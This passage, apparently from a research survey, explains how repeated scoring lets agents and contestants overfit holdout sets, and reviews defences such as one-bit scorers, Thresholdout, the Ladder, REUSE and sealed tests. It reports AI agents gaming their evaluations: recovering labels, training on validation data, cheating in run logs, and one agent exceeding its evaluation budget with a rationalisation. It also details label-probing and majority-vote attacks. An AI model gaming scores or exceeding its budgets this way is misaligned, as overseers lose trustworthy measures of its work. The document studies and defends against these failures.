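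The one-bit scorer also permits a guarantee. The researchers allowed at most 50 queries and stopped a run after seven improvements. The first answer is always yes, because there is nothing to beat. A transcript with seven improvements is determined by which six of the other 49 answers are yes, so there are 13,983,816 possible transcripts, which amounts to about 24 leaked bits. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all these transcripts gives a margin of 4.7 points for a validation set of 5,000. Counting every answer as a full bit would widen the margin to about 6.2 points.

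For the j-th improvement, the general formula is

margin = √( ln(2·N_j/δ_j) / 2n )

where N_j is the number of ways to place the other j − 1 improvements among the remaining queries, n is the number of examples and δ_j is the allowed chance of failure at that step. The margin starts at 2.4 points for the first improvement and widens as more of them reveal information. A more precise calculation, which uses the fact that scores near 100% vary less than scores near 50%, brought the margins down to between 0.6 and 2.5 points on the five classification tasks. The observed gaps between the two sets were between 0 and 1.9 points, and all fell within these margins.

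The organiser has to fix both limits before the run. Choosing them afterwards, to make the margin look small, would invalidate the calculation.

### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues propose that hundreds of full scores caused so little overfitting because successful strategies can be described briefly. An agent may receive thousands of bits of feedback, but its final method is a handful of familiar choices that an expert could write on a sticky note. In 2021, Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang had suggested measuring overfitting similarly, by how long a description of the method an expert would need if they knew the field but had learned nothing from the test set.

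The counting argument for transcripts also applies to short messages, because each one leads to a particular model, whatever the validation set contains.

To test the idea, the researchers used three agents in turn:

1. An explorer searched for a good model with the help of validation scores.
2. A compressor read the explorer's records and described its strategy in at most 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
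3. A reproducer, starting afresh, received only this description and the training data, and trained a model of its own.

The reproducer never saw the validation set, the explorer's code or any scores. The experiment covered 41 checkpoints where an explorer had set a new best score. At 38 of them, the reproducer's score was no more than 5% worse than the explorer's in relative terms. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. Doubling the token limit to 64 gave the same totals.

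The descriptions carried useful information. On the six tasks where the researchers tested empty descriptions, reproducers only matched the explorers' first attempts. In a language-modelling task, performance held up with a 16-token description but dropped sharply with an eight-token one, which lost details such as the batch size.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, 32 tokens can carry about 530 bits, which gives a margin of about 20 points for 5,000 examples. Bertran and colleagues argue that the tokens actually carry far less information, because the compressor writes in standard machine learning shorthand and most strings of tokens would be nonsense. That is plausible, but they have no agreed way to measure it. The guarantee also covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

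Allowing a 5% relative difference is also quite generous. If the explorer scores 94%, a reproducer with 89.5% still passes. The direct comparison with the second set is therefore the best evidence that the explorers hadn't overfitted, and the short descriptions suggest why they hadn't.

Another possible weakness is that the language model may have seen the validation examples during its original training, so the short description may not be its only source of information about them. The researchers think this is unlikely to explain their results, partly because performance collapses when the description gets too short. They also banned pretrained models on tasks such as ImageNet, where those models might have been trained on the validation data.

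### Overfitting on purpose

If good strategies are short, overfitted ones should not be reproducible from a short description. To test this, Bertran and colleagues tried to make their agents overfit. They gave the agents the labelled validation examples and told them that their sole objective was to maximise the validation score. The prompt also included the sentence "Past agents have achieved very strong results on this exact task."

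They also shrank the validation set on five of the eight tasks. CIFAR-10's went from 5,000 images to 200, with some labels deliberately wrong, and ImageNet's from 25,000 to 500.

The agents soon began training on the validation examples. Some mixed them into the training data, and others trained only on them in a final phase. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the score on the second set.

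The researchers then had fresh agents reproduce each checkpoint from a description of up to 128 tokens. They flagged a checkpoint if the explorer's validation score was more than 5% better than the reproducer's:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitted | 38 | 0 |
| Not overfitted | 6 | 58 |

The test caught every overfitted checkpoint and wrongly flagged about 9% of the others. A good strategy can fail the test because it needs more detail than the description has room for. An organiser could use the test without a second set of examples, because it compares two scores on the same validation set. But where overfitting is rare, most flags would be false. If one checkpoint in 100 had overfitted, the test would probably flag that one and about nine good ones.

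The test works partly because the description is short and partly because the reproducer had no validation images. The correct labels of 200 CIFAR-10 images take up about 660 bits, and 128 tokens can hold roughly 2,100, so a compressor could in principle have passed on every label. But the reproducer would have had no images to match them with.

The test can also miss hacks like those in the April study. Recovering five labels or using a moderately lucky seed changes the score too little to be noticed. A shortcut such as "choose the most common answer" would pass easily because it can be described in five words and works every time. Gallego's program with a fast path for the value 2 would probably pass too, if the reproducer's program ran on the same measured configurations. Failure to reproduce a score suggests that it depends on particular examples, but a trick with a short description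 can still pass.

### Why the studies found such different behaviour

The table compares the conditions in the three main studies:

| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Bertran and colleagues, ordinary runs | Bertran and colleagues, stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal given to agents | Raise the PGR | Raise safety scores within set rules | Try a range of approaches | Maximise the validation score |
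| Scored examples | Visible, without labels | Hidden | Hidden | Visible, with labels |
| Evidence of a problem | Hacks the agents used | Cheating in the agents' logs | Gap between two sets | Gap between two sets |
| Result | Several kinds of hack | 39 of 1,601 runs | Small gaps on all eight tasks | Large gaps at 38 of 102 checkpoints |

Access to individual examples probably explains much of the contrast between April and June. The April agents could change the prediction for one chosen example, while the agents in the ordinary June runs could not see the examples they needed to single out. Several hundred rounds did little harm when agents could not see the examples, so the number of queries matters less than one might expect.

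Detailed feedback can lead agents to overfit even in a short search. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), coding agents worked on recordings of Quran recitation and received a failure report that at first included the expected answers. The researchers removed these answers and told the agents that a separate test set existed. Three Claude runs of seven to 12 experiments each still had 1.6 to 2.0 times as much error on the separate test as on the examples they had optimised for. This is weak evidence because it comes from three runs on one task, and some gap is normal when a program has been tuned on the examples used to score it.

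The choice of metric also affects how much a small leak raises the score. PGR divides a change in accuracy by the gap between teacher and ceiling. With a gap of 20 points, one point of accuracy gained by luck adds 0.05 to PGR. An agent scored on PGR can therefore gain more from a few leaked labels or a lucky seed than the change in accuracy suggests.

The researchers also judged agents by different criteria. Wen and colleagues looked at what agents did, so recovering five labels counted as a hack however little it changed the score. Bertran and colleagues looked at the effect on the score, and in the stress test they counted only gaps of more than 10%. An agent that recovered five labels could therefore count as a hack in the first study but pass as honest in the second, because five extra correct answers out of 5,000 would add only a tenth of a percentage point, far too little to show up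 as a gap between the two sets.

The studies suggest that an agent can learn a great deal from repeated scores without overfitting, and that it may attack the scorer without being told to. They don't establish how much the wording of the instructions matters, because the stress test changed both the instructions and the access, and on most tasks the size of the validation set too. Bertran and colleagues did not test agents with the aggressive prompt and only scores, or agents with the neutral prompt and visible labels. All three studies used versions of Claude Opus, and other models may behave differently.

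## Scoring services that add noise or give back less

Bertran and colleagues' agents did as well with one-bit answers as with full scores, so a service may be able to withhold much of each score without harming honest submitters. It can also add random noise to the score. Researchers have designed several services that do one or both. Most have a proof that scores stay valid under adaptive queries, but the proofs cover different things and often require impractical settings.

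### Adding noise to every score

The majority vote depends on knowing which random lists scored above 50%, and with 10,000 patients, chance typically moves a score by only half a point. If the service adds noise of 1.5 points, a list that really scored 49.7% may appear to have scored 51%, and the submitter will then keep its votes when they should be reversed.

If the added noise is c times as large as the chance variation, the gain from the vote shrinks by a factor of about √(1 + c²). With c = 3, a vote of 1,000 lists raises the final score by about three points instead of ten. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, simulated the attack and found that noise of this size mostly neutralised it. But a submitter can still gain the full ten points by sending ten times as many lists.

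More queries therefore call for more noise, which makes every score less accurate. Differential privacy shows how to balance the two. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ. One patient changes the accuracy by 1/n, so the privacy loss from one answer is roughly 1/(σn). Over k answers, the advanced composition theorem gives a total of roughly √k times that. A theorem by Bassily and colleagues, which Hardt uses, turns this total into a limit on overfitting. It shows that the gap between measured and true score is at most a constant times the total privacy loss. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error in a reported score is

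error ≈ σ + √k/(σn)

The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at σ = k^(1/4)/√n, so the error also grows like k^(1/4)/√n. With exact scores, the error grows like √(k/n). Hardt proved that a service can't avoid the √(k/n) rate if its answers stay within 1/(2√n) of the measured scores, which is half a percentage point for 10,000 patients.

For a holdout of n = 10,000 examples and k = 10,000 queries, the error without noise, √(k/n), is 1, or 100 percentage points, so the scores could be worthless. With noise, the error is k^(1/4)/√n = 10/100, or ten points. The following table gives both rates for a holdout of 10,000. The rates leave out constants, so they show how fast the error grows, not how large it would be in practice.

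| Queries | Exact scores, in points | Noisy scores, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | over 100 | 32 |
| 100,000,000 | over 100 | 100 |

The noisy scores become useless at n² queries, the same point at which Steinke and Ullman showed that every efficient service can fail. The noise harms honest submitters long before that. For 10,000 queries, the best noise level is around ten points, so a submitter could not detect a real two-point improvement.

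### Scoring each submission on a small random sample

Scoring each submission on a few randomly chosen patients can give the same protection without added noise. *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Blanc, 2023) proved that this works if the service draws a fresh sample for every query and each answer has few possible values.

For accuracy scores, the sample should contain about n/√k patients, which is 100 per query with 10,000 patients and 10,000 queries. A score based on 100 patients typically strays by about five points, so sampling alone adds roughly as much noise as the formula above requires. Sampling also saves computing, because the service runs each model on 100 records instead of 10,000.

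The holdout is protected because the submitter doesn't know which patients were in the sample. Blanc proved that a yes-or-no answer about one randomly drawn patient carries, on average, at most 4/n natural units of information about the holdout, or about 0.0006 bits when n is 10,000. A score on 100 patients counts as 100 such answers, so 10,000 scores carry at most about 580 bits in total, whereas 10,000 exact accuracy scores could carry up to 133,000 bits.

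The method also covers other questions, such as whether a model gets at least 80 of 100 sampled patients right. Answering 10,000 such questions with fresh patients each time would require a million patients. Sampling repeatedly from one holdout requires only about 14,000, ignoring constants.

*Adaptive data analysis via subsampling*, a blog post on Blanc's work, explains why that work doesn't transfer easily to leaderboards. Small samples make it hard to tell which of two submissions is better, since two equally accurate models scored on different samples of 100 patients typically differ by about six points. Finer scores also use up more of the information allowance, so the organiser has to choose between precision and the number of queries. Blanc's theorems cover conclusions drawn from the whole transcript, and it isn't obvious how to turn them into a guarantee about the top score at each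 moment.

### Answering from the training data when possible

Most submitters have labelled training data of their own, and a sound model should score about the same on it as on the holdout. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used this to design Thresholdout. The service holds both the training set and the holdout, and it handles each query as follows:

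1. Calculate the submission's score on both sets.
2. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, return the training score.
3. If they differ by more, return the holdout score with noise added, and deduct one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

Suppose the threshold is four points. If a model scores 75% on the training set and 73% on the holdout, the service reports 75%. If a model scores 90% on the training set and 72% on the holdout, the service reports a score near 72% and reduces the budget by one. The service also adds noise to the threshold, so submitters can't find its exact value.

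When a model's scores on the training data and the holdout are close, the submitter learns only that they are close. Such answers don't use up the service's budget. Dwork and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every answer stays within a chosen distance of the true score until the budget runs out. The number of queries can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that overfit the training data stays below roughly the square of that size.

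Because the constants in the proof are very large, the formula requires a holdout of about 69 million records to keep 1,000 answers within five points with 95% probability, even with a budget of only ten overfitted queries.

Dwork and colleagues' experiment used much smaller numbers. They gave a simulated analyst 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 variables. The variables and the yes-or-no labels were random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was larger than chance would typically produce, then combined up to 500 of them into a classifier by vote.

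With an ordinary holdout, the classifier's reported accuracy was over 63% on both sets, again because of the majority vote. About 503 of the 10,000 variables pass both checks by chance, and their average correlation on the holdout is about 1.5 standard deviations, or 0.015. A vote of 500 such variables labels 63% of the records correctly.

With Thresholdout, the analyst no longer overfitted the holdout, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about four points, the size of the threshold. In another version of the experiment, 20 of the variables had a weak but real link to the label. The analyst still found a good classifier, so the protection did not hide the real pattern. These results show that Thresholdout can stop one simple kind of overfitting. However, the experiment used lower settings than the proof requires and a different type of noise, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

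Thresholdout's weak point is its budget. A submitter can use it up by repeatedly sending models that do well on the training data and badly on the holdout, and everyone who shares the holdout then has to wait for a new one. The service also needs a training score, which a list of predictions for hidden patients doesn't have, but Dwork and colleagues point out that any other estimate can take its place. For a random list, the estimate could be 50%. On 10,000 patients, a four-point difference from that estimate would be eight standard deviations, so the service would return 50% almost every time, and the submitter couldn't use those scores to choose lists for the majority vote.

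The same paper describes SparseValidate, a simpler service that needs no noise. It returns only whether a check failed and stops after a fixed number of failures. With 1,000 checks and at most ten failures, the transcript has about 2^78 possible versions instead of 2^1000. On 10,000 items, that reduces the 95% margin for the final submission from 18.7 points to 5.3. SparseValidate doesn't report the size of an error, so the submitter has to find that out another way.

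### Reporting only clear improvements

People mainly want a leaderboard to show the best score so far, so Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to report little else. The organiser chooses a step size, and the service compares each submission's measured score with the best score it has reported. If the new score is higher by more than one step, the service reports it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats its previous best.

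If the step is one point and the best score reported so far is 71%, the service reports 71% for a submission that scores 71.8% or 64%, and 72% for one that scores 72.3%. A submitter who changes one prediction out of 1,000 will therefore usually see no change in the reported score.

The Ladder guarantees only that its reported score stays close to the true score of the best submission so far. It doesn't estimate the other submissions' scores, so the n² limit on services that must answer every query accurately doesn't apply to it.

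The proof counts possible transcripts. Because the reported score can only rise, and by at least about a step each time, a step of η allows at most about 1/η rises. Specifying when each rise happened and what the new score was takes roughly log(k/η) bits, so the whole transcript carries about log(k/η)/η bits. A smaller step makes the scores more precise but lets more information out. The best compromise gives an error of about

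(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

where k is the number of submissions. Because k appears only inside the logarithm, extra submissions do little harm. On 10,000 items with a step of five points, Blum and Hardt's bound limits the error to about 16 points after 1,000 submissions and 19 points after a million. For 1,000 exact accuracy scores, counting transcripts gave a margin of 68 points.

Few competitors would want a leaderboard that moves in steps of five points, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version without a fixed step. It requires a larger lead when the new submission differs more from the best one so far. If the two disagree about 200 of 1,000 patients, the new one must lead by at least 15 patients. In the earlier example, submission B led submission A by 14, so this version would not have reported B's lead.

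In tests, this version resisted the majority-vote attack. Random lists seldom set records, because each record is harder to beat than the last. Even if any improvement counted as a record, 1,000 random lists would set only about seven. When Blum and Hardt let the attacker vote with only the record-setting lists, the final score was no further off than the luckiest random list's score would be.

They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 3,600 test items for the public ranking and 8,400 for the private one. The Ladder changed the order of only three places in the public top ten and two in the private top ten. Most of those top submissions were too close to distinguish statistically anyway. Competitors had overfitted very little in this contest, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to an ordinary ranking but doesn't show how much it protects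 against overfitting.

The version without a fixed step uses a statistical test that Blum and Hardt describe as mainly heuristic, and a submitter can get around it. If two files differ in only two predictions, and both changes are right, the new file leads by two patients, while the test requires a lead of only about 1.4. Suppose the submitter already knows some of the outcomes and deliberately gets those patients wrong. Each new file then corrects one of these mistakes and also changes the prediction for an unknown patient. A new score appears only if both changes are right, so the submitter learns the unknown patient's outcome. Each rise in the score uses up one deliberate mistake, so a submitter who starts with enough of these mistakes could recover every label.

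Multiple accounts weaken the Ladder too if each account has its own best score. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the holdout needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. For a holdout of fixed size, 200 accounts would therefore make the error almost six times as large. Blum and Hardt instead propose keeping one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard, which works regardless of who sent each submission.

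### A Ladder with noise

The plain majority vote fails against the Ladder because random lists soon stop setting records. Hardt's shifted majority attack solves this problem using patients whose outcomes are almost certain. The submitter starts by predicting most of these outcomes wrong, then corrects a few more in each new random list. Each list therefore has a good chance of setting a record even if its other predictions are only average.

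The attack can continue until the score runs out of room to rise. If the Ladder's error is α, that allows about 1/α useful answers. Putting k = 1/α into the two error rates from the start of this section gives

- exact scores: α = √(1/(αn)), so α = n^(−1/3)
- noisy scores: α = (1/α)^(1/4)/√n, so α = n^(−2/5)

Hardt proved that no leaderboard with n test items can guarantee an error better than n^(−1/3) if the scores it reports are nearly exact. The "shaky" Ladder reaches n^(−2/5) by adding noise to the threshold, the comparison and the reported score. For 10,000 items, this lowers the error from 4.6 points to 2.5, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the submissions were fixed in advance, the error would be one point. Nobody knows whether a leaderboard can get closer to one point with adaptive submissions, but Hardt showed that any improvement would also improve the best known methods for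 answering general adaptive queries.

With 1,000 submissions and a holdout of 10,000 items, the settings in the proof are unusable because the service would report a new score only after an improvement of about 52 percentage points. Hardt says these settings were chosen to prove the theorem and may not suit practical use. The simulations suggest that much less noise is enough to stop a majority-vote attack, but they don't rule out a better attack.

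### Promotion-only feedback

A program that keeps improving an AI system may need only a decision on whether to keep each change, not a score. REUSE, which Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, returns only that decision. In each round, a proposer suggests up to K modified versions of the current system. REUSE compares them with the current system on a fixed evaluation set and reports which one, if any, replaces it. Sun and colleagues call this replacement a promotion.

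Gallego proved that even one-bit answers can inflate a score at the rate √(k/n). Because returning less information isn't enough by itself, REUSE also makes each promotion harder to earn as the number of possible histories grows.

The comparison uses a paired sign test, which ignores every item that both systems get right or both get wrong. Suppose the systems disagree on 200 patients, and the candidate is right on 107 of them. If the candidate were no better than the current system, it would have at most a 50% chance of being right in each disagreement. A fair coin lands heads at least 107 times in 200 tosses about 18% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the candidate is better. With one candidate in the first round, REUSE requires a result that chance would produce at most 0.6% of the time, so the candidate would have to be right on at least 119 of the 200.

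The 0.6% comes from an error budget for the whole run. If the organiser allows a 5% chance of any false promotion, REUSE gives each comparison in round t, after p promotions, a share of

δ = 0.05 × 1/(t(t + 1)) × 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)) ÷ (number of histories × K)

Half of each share is used for the sign test, and the other half for a lower limit on the size of the improvement. At round t, the number of possible histories is the number of ways to choose the p promotion rounds from the t − 1 earlier rounds, multiplied by K^p for the possible winners, where K is the number of candidates per round. With eight candidates per round, there are 45 × 64 = 2,880 possible histories at round 11 after two promotions. Each comparison then gets a share of about 1.4 in a billion.

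The proposer gets information about the evaluation set only through the promotions, so for any fixed history of promotions, the candidates don't depend on the evaluation set. The sign test is therefore valid for each candidate, and the shares of the error probability add up to at most 5%. With at least 95% probability, every promotion in the run is a real improvement, however the proposer works.

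The drawback is that REUSE misses small improvements. If two systems disagree on 10% of 2,000 items, a candidate must truly be about 2.7 points better to have a good chance of promotion in the first of these rounds, and 4.6 points better by round 11.

Sun and colleagues proved that some tightening is unavoidable for a broad class of threshold rules. Their attacker combines a small real improvement with a random change that makes no difference on average. From a promotion, the attacker learns that the random change happens to suit the evaluation set. After enough promotions, the attacker submits all the lucky changes together without any further improvement, and a rule that has stayed too lenient promotes the result. The proof uses graded scores instead of pass or fail, so it doesn't exactly cover REUSE's test.

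### REUSE on forest data

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a set of records about patches of forest. The task was to predict whether a patch had one particular type of cover. In each round, a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to a standard machine-learning program. The researchers ran every method for 200 rounds with each of 30 random seeds. They measured true gains on 50,000 separate examples and counted a promotion as false if it brought no gain there.

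The table shows the results for five of the eight methods with an evaluation set of 2,000. Gains are averages per run, and promotions are totals over all 30 runs.

| Promotion rule | True gain, in points | Promotions | False promotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest measured score | 7.04 | 390 | 75 (19.2%) |
| Elite, which builds on one of the four best systems | 6.72 | 429 | 89 (20.7%) |
| 5% test for every candidate | 6.45 | 193 | 4 (2.1%) |
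| 5% shared equally among 1,600 candidates | 2.35 | 38 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 97 | 0 |

REUSE gained as much as the simplest rule, though it made no false promotions and the simplest rule made 75. Later rounds evidently made up for those false promotions. REUSE's advantage is that each step in its record is reliable, which matters more when a false improvement does serious harm or when someone wants to know which changes worked.

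The experiment provides limited evidence about adaptive reuse. REUSE screened candidates on a development set of 20,000 examples, ten times the size of the evaluation set. In a later series of ten runs, it used the evaluation set only about four times per run. A variant that tested a candidate on the evaluation set in every round also made no false promotions, but it averaged one promotion per run with 2,000 examples and 3.3 with 10,000.

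The rule that shared the 5% equally also made no false promotions, although it doesn't account for possible histories. The results therefore don't show that counting histories prevented the errors. The sign test did make a difference in an experiment with a weaker development screen. REUSE rejected all nine candidates that brought no gain, while a version without the sign test made six false promotions in ten runs.

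The lower limit on total improvement was also very cautious. In the later series, the system improved by 6.38 points on average, but REUSE could certify only 0.74. All these results come from one classification task and a small proposer model that chose from a fixed menu of changes. A stronger agent that writes its own code might find more ways to exploit the evaluation set. The theorem would still apply as long as the agent learned nothing about that set except the promotions.

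### Rounding without counting

Many services round their scores and set no limit based on how much the answers reveal. Rounding alone doesn't stop the majority vote.

Rounding can even help the attacker slightly. If the service rounds to a whole percentage point on 10,000 patients, about a third of random lists have a score other than 50%. A submitter can ignore the rest, reverse the lists that score 49% or less, and take a majority vote. Out of 1,000 lists, about 317 are used in the vote, and the final list scores about 60.7%, compared with 60.0% for an ordinary vote that uses exact scores. The lists close to 50% contribute little, so leaving them out works like giving more weight to the others.

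Coarser rounding fails if the submitter knows a few labels. Suppose the service rounds to the nearest five points and the submitter knows 500 of the 10,000 labels. Lists with those 500 right and the rest random score 52.5% on average, which is the boundary between rounding to 50% and rounding to 55%. The rounded score then shows whether each list scored above or below average, so the majority vote still works.

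Rounding does help an organiser who limits the number of answers. A score rounded to a whole percentage point has 101 possible values, so it carries at most 6.7 bits, compared with 13.3 for an exact score on 10,000 items. For 100 answers, this reduces the 95% margin from 21.5 points to 15.3.

A test can also make rounding look safer than it is. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, simulated an attacker who made 8,000 queries about 200 records. With unprotected scores, the gap between measured and true results reached 3.24 on their scale, about twice the 1.64 they allowed. Rounding, the Ladder and fresh random samples all kept the gap below that limit. But the simulation tested these methods against only one attacker, who may not have tried to place scores on a rounding boundary.

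### Valid scores can still reveal labels

A guarantee that scores are valid doesn't keep every label secret. Dwork and colleagues point out that short answers can keep scores valid and still violate differential privacy, since even a few bits can reveal information about one person.

The Ladder can reveal a label each time the score rises. If one file gets the old score and the next file, which differs in a single prediction, gets a new score, the changed prediction must be right. REUSE has the same weakness when submitters control individual predictions. If a candidate fails and a copy with one changed prediction is promoted in the next round, the change must have been right, because the test for promotion is stricter in that round.

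Random samples don't hide labels reliably either. Suppose the service counts a blank prediction as wrong, and a submitter leaves every prediction blank except a "yes" for patient 417. Any score above zero means that patient 417 returned to hospital. If the service scores each submission on a new random sample of 100 of the 10,000 patients, submitting this file 300 times gives a 95% chance that at least one sample includes patient 417. All 300 scores are valid estimates, because the file's true score is almost zero. Blanc notes that scoring on random samples doesn't necessarily provide a useful level of differential privacy.

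Noise protects individual records if the organiser adds enough of it for the whole transcript. Thresholdout with the settings in its proof would limit how much anyone could learn about patient 417. The smaller amounts of noise that worked in simulations mainly slow label probing. On a test set of 10,000 patients, one changed prediction moves the score by only 0.01 points. With noise of 1.5 points, a submitter would have to average about 90,000 scores to read that label with reasonable confidence, even if they knew the exact score of the original file.

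## Submission limits, sealed final tests and fresh test data

If the service accepts only 100 submissions, nobody can average 90,000 noisy scores. Organisers can therefore leave the scores exact and control how many they release, when they release them and how long they use the test data.

### What a submission limit still allows

Even a limit of six submissions lets a submitter recover five chosen labels. Daily limits allow far more submissions over a long contest, since five a day for 70 days makes 350.

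Some organisers therefore also limit the total number of submissions. In a 70-day contest on finding fish ponds in satellite images, the platform's staff told an entrant that they had reduced the limits from ten submissions a day and 300 in total to five a day and 100 in total (jonanakai, 2026).

The table shows what one submitter could do under several limits if the labels are coin tosses. The last two columns give the rise, in percentage points, in the measured score from a majority vote of random lists.

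| Limit | Submissions | Labels recovered one at a time | Vote, 1,000 items | Vote, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two a week for 24 weeks | 48 | 47 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| 100 in total | 100 | 99 | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| 300 in total | 300 | 299 | 16.9 | 5.5 |
| Five a day for 70 days | 350 | 349 | 18.1 | 5.9 |

Cutting the total number of submissions from 300 to 100 reduces the vote's gain by only about 40%, because the gain grows with the square root of the number of lists. Making the test set ten times larger reduces the gain by about as much as cutting the limit to a tenth.

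### One team, thirty accounts

The ImageNet challenge allowed two submissions a week to its test server. ImageNet (2015) announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to send at least 200 submissions in under six months, when the limit allowed about 48. The team sent more than 40 in five days. Thirty accounts can send 60 submissions a week without any account breaking the limit, so a check on each account could have missed even the five-day burst.

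The organisers said that exceeding the submission limit gave the team two advantages. It could pick the best of many similar models by test score, and it could use test scores to decide which methods to develop further. The first advantage grows slowly with the number of models tested, since the top score among 200 equally good models is typically about 2.7 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.2 among 48. The second is adaptive, so it can add up over many rounds. The organisers asked the team not to submit for 12 months, and the team apologised.

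Organisers can look for accounts that send the same work. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) quotes a report on ToothFairy2, a medical-imaging contest that counted only each team's latest submission. Its organisers found accounts with identical scores across many classes and test cases, which independently trained models would almost never produce, and removed the duplicates. This check catches copies of one model, but it would miss a majority vote built from random lists sent by 30 accounts, because those lists are no more alike than expected by chance.

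A limit therefore has to cover all accounts together, and the service has to count the submissions itself. *VeRO* (2026) tests AI agents that improve other agents. One agent had a budget of eight evaluations on the training questions but ran nine, reasoning that this was "within 8 budget if we count v1 as shared".

### Keeping a second score back

Submission limits slow the leak of information about a test set, but sealing the test prevents any leak until the end. Kaggle seals the private part of its test sets this way. Hugging Face's *Understanding the leaderboard* describes the same arrangement on its competition platform, which calculates the public and private scores for each submission at once but shows only the public score until the competition ends.

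Suppose the organisers split 10,000 patients into 3,000 public and 7,000 private ones. A submitter who takes a majority vote of 300 random lists would score about 60% on the public part and about 50% on the private part. Since nobody has seen a private score, the choice of final entry does not depend on the 7,000 private patients. Hoeffding's margin of 1.6 points therefore applies to the entry's private score, however many public scores the submitter used. This is slightly less precise than testing on all 10,000 patients together, which would have given a margin of 1.4 points.

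The organisers still have to decide which submission counts. IgChar asked about this on DrivenData, in the thread *Can participants select which submissions will be considered at the end*, and learned that the platform automatically uses the submission with the best private score. A participant in another thread, *Submission, which submission do you take as a final score*, objected that this overfits the private data. An entrant could submit one model with several cut-offs, and the version with the best private score would count.

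The objection is correct, but the harm is limited. The choice comes after all submissions are in, so no submission depends on a private score. With 300 submissions, the margin of error on 7,000 patients widens from 1.6 to 2.6 points. The rule's unfairness is a bigger problem than its inaccuracy, since a team that sends 300 versions gets 300 times as many chances to be lucky as a team that sends one.

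Organisers lose much more protection if they reuse the same private set the following year. Suppose the platform reveals every submission's private score when the contest closes. The submitter with 300 random lists would then also have 300 private scores, and the lists' majority vote would score about 56.6% on the same patients in the next contest. Honest teams would also adapt to the private set, because they would start from the methods with the best private scores.

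The same thing happens inside an organisation that tests a model on sealed data, sees it fail, improves it and tests it again. *RSI-PDEbench* (2026) has AI agents write programs that solve differential equations, with up to 90 validation submissions per experiment. An independent evaluator then scores the saved programs on hidden cases and returns nothing to the running agent. If researchers used those scores to redesign the agent and tested it on the same cases, the cases would no longer be sealed, because the researchers would have passed on information about them even though no agent had seen a hidden score.

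Assembling test data late is one way to keep it out of an agent's reach. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), the researchers built the final test from economic data for 2017 to 2025 only after the agent had finished its search. They warn that an agent with internet access could have downloaded such data.

Cioppa and colleagues also describe a proposal for a sealed exam. All participants submit finished systems, an independent party runs them on tasks nobody has seen, and the organisers then publish the tasks. This prevents the tasks from being reused, but every exam needs new ones.

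### Why new data restores the guarantee, and what it costs

If the organisers draw 1,000 new patients after a team has finished its model, the model can't depend on which patients they drew, so Hoeffding's margin is again 4.3 points, even if the team made ten thousand adaptive queries on the old holdout. The new patients must come from the same population, which can be hard to arrange, as the new ImageNet test set showed.

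Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculated how many labelled examples a service needs to check each new version of a model against a required accuracy. The table gives the number needed for 32 versions if there is to be a 99.99% probability that all the results are reliable.

| Arrangement | Accuracy within 5 points | Accuracy within 1 point |
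|---|---|---|
| Developers see no results | 2,536 | 63,381 |
| Developers see pass or fail each time | 6,279 | 156,956 |
| New test set for every version | 81,152 | 2,028,192 |

Reusing one test set with pass-or-fail answers takes about 8% as many examples as collecting a new set for every version. Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical, because two to four engineers can produce that many in a day at two seconds per label. But hospital outcomes take a month to arrive, and a label that requires a specialist's judgment takes much longer than two seconds.

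Comparing two versions can take fewer labels, because only the examples where their predictions differ need to be labeled. If the versions differ on at most 10% of examples, Renggli and colleagues can measure the difference in accuracy to within one point with about 2,200 labels.

### A benchmark that changes every month

LiveBench tests language models on mathematics, coding, data analysis and other subjects. According to *LiveBench* (2024), the organisers replace about a sixth of its 1,000 questions each month, so the whole set turns over in about six months. They replace the oldest and easiest tasks first and delay publishing new questions by a month, which keeps about a sixth of the set private. *Position* (2026) gives the same refresh rate and analyses 58 models from the leaderboard.

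Scores from different editions are not directly comparable, so the organisers run 40 to 50 leading models on the new questions each month. After the first two updates, the average score of models included in every edition had fallen by about 1.2% because the questions had become harder. The order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.997 between successive editions.

That correlation makes the editions look more interchangeable than the evidence supports, because successive editions shared most of their questions. The first update added 90 questions without removing any, and the second replaced 132. Editions six months apart may share none.

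Even small changes to a benchmark can affect scores. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that corrections affecting about 14% of the tasks in an office-work benchmark raised GPT-4's score from 49% to 57%. Someone who compared a new model's score on the corrected benchmark with GPT-4's old score would have mistaken those eight points for progress.

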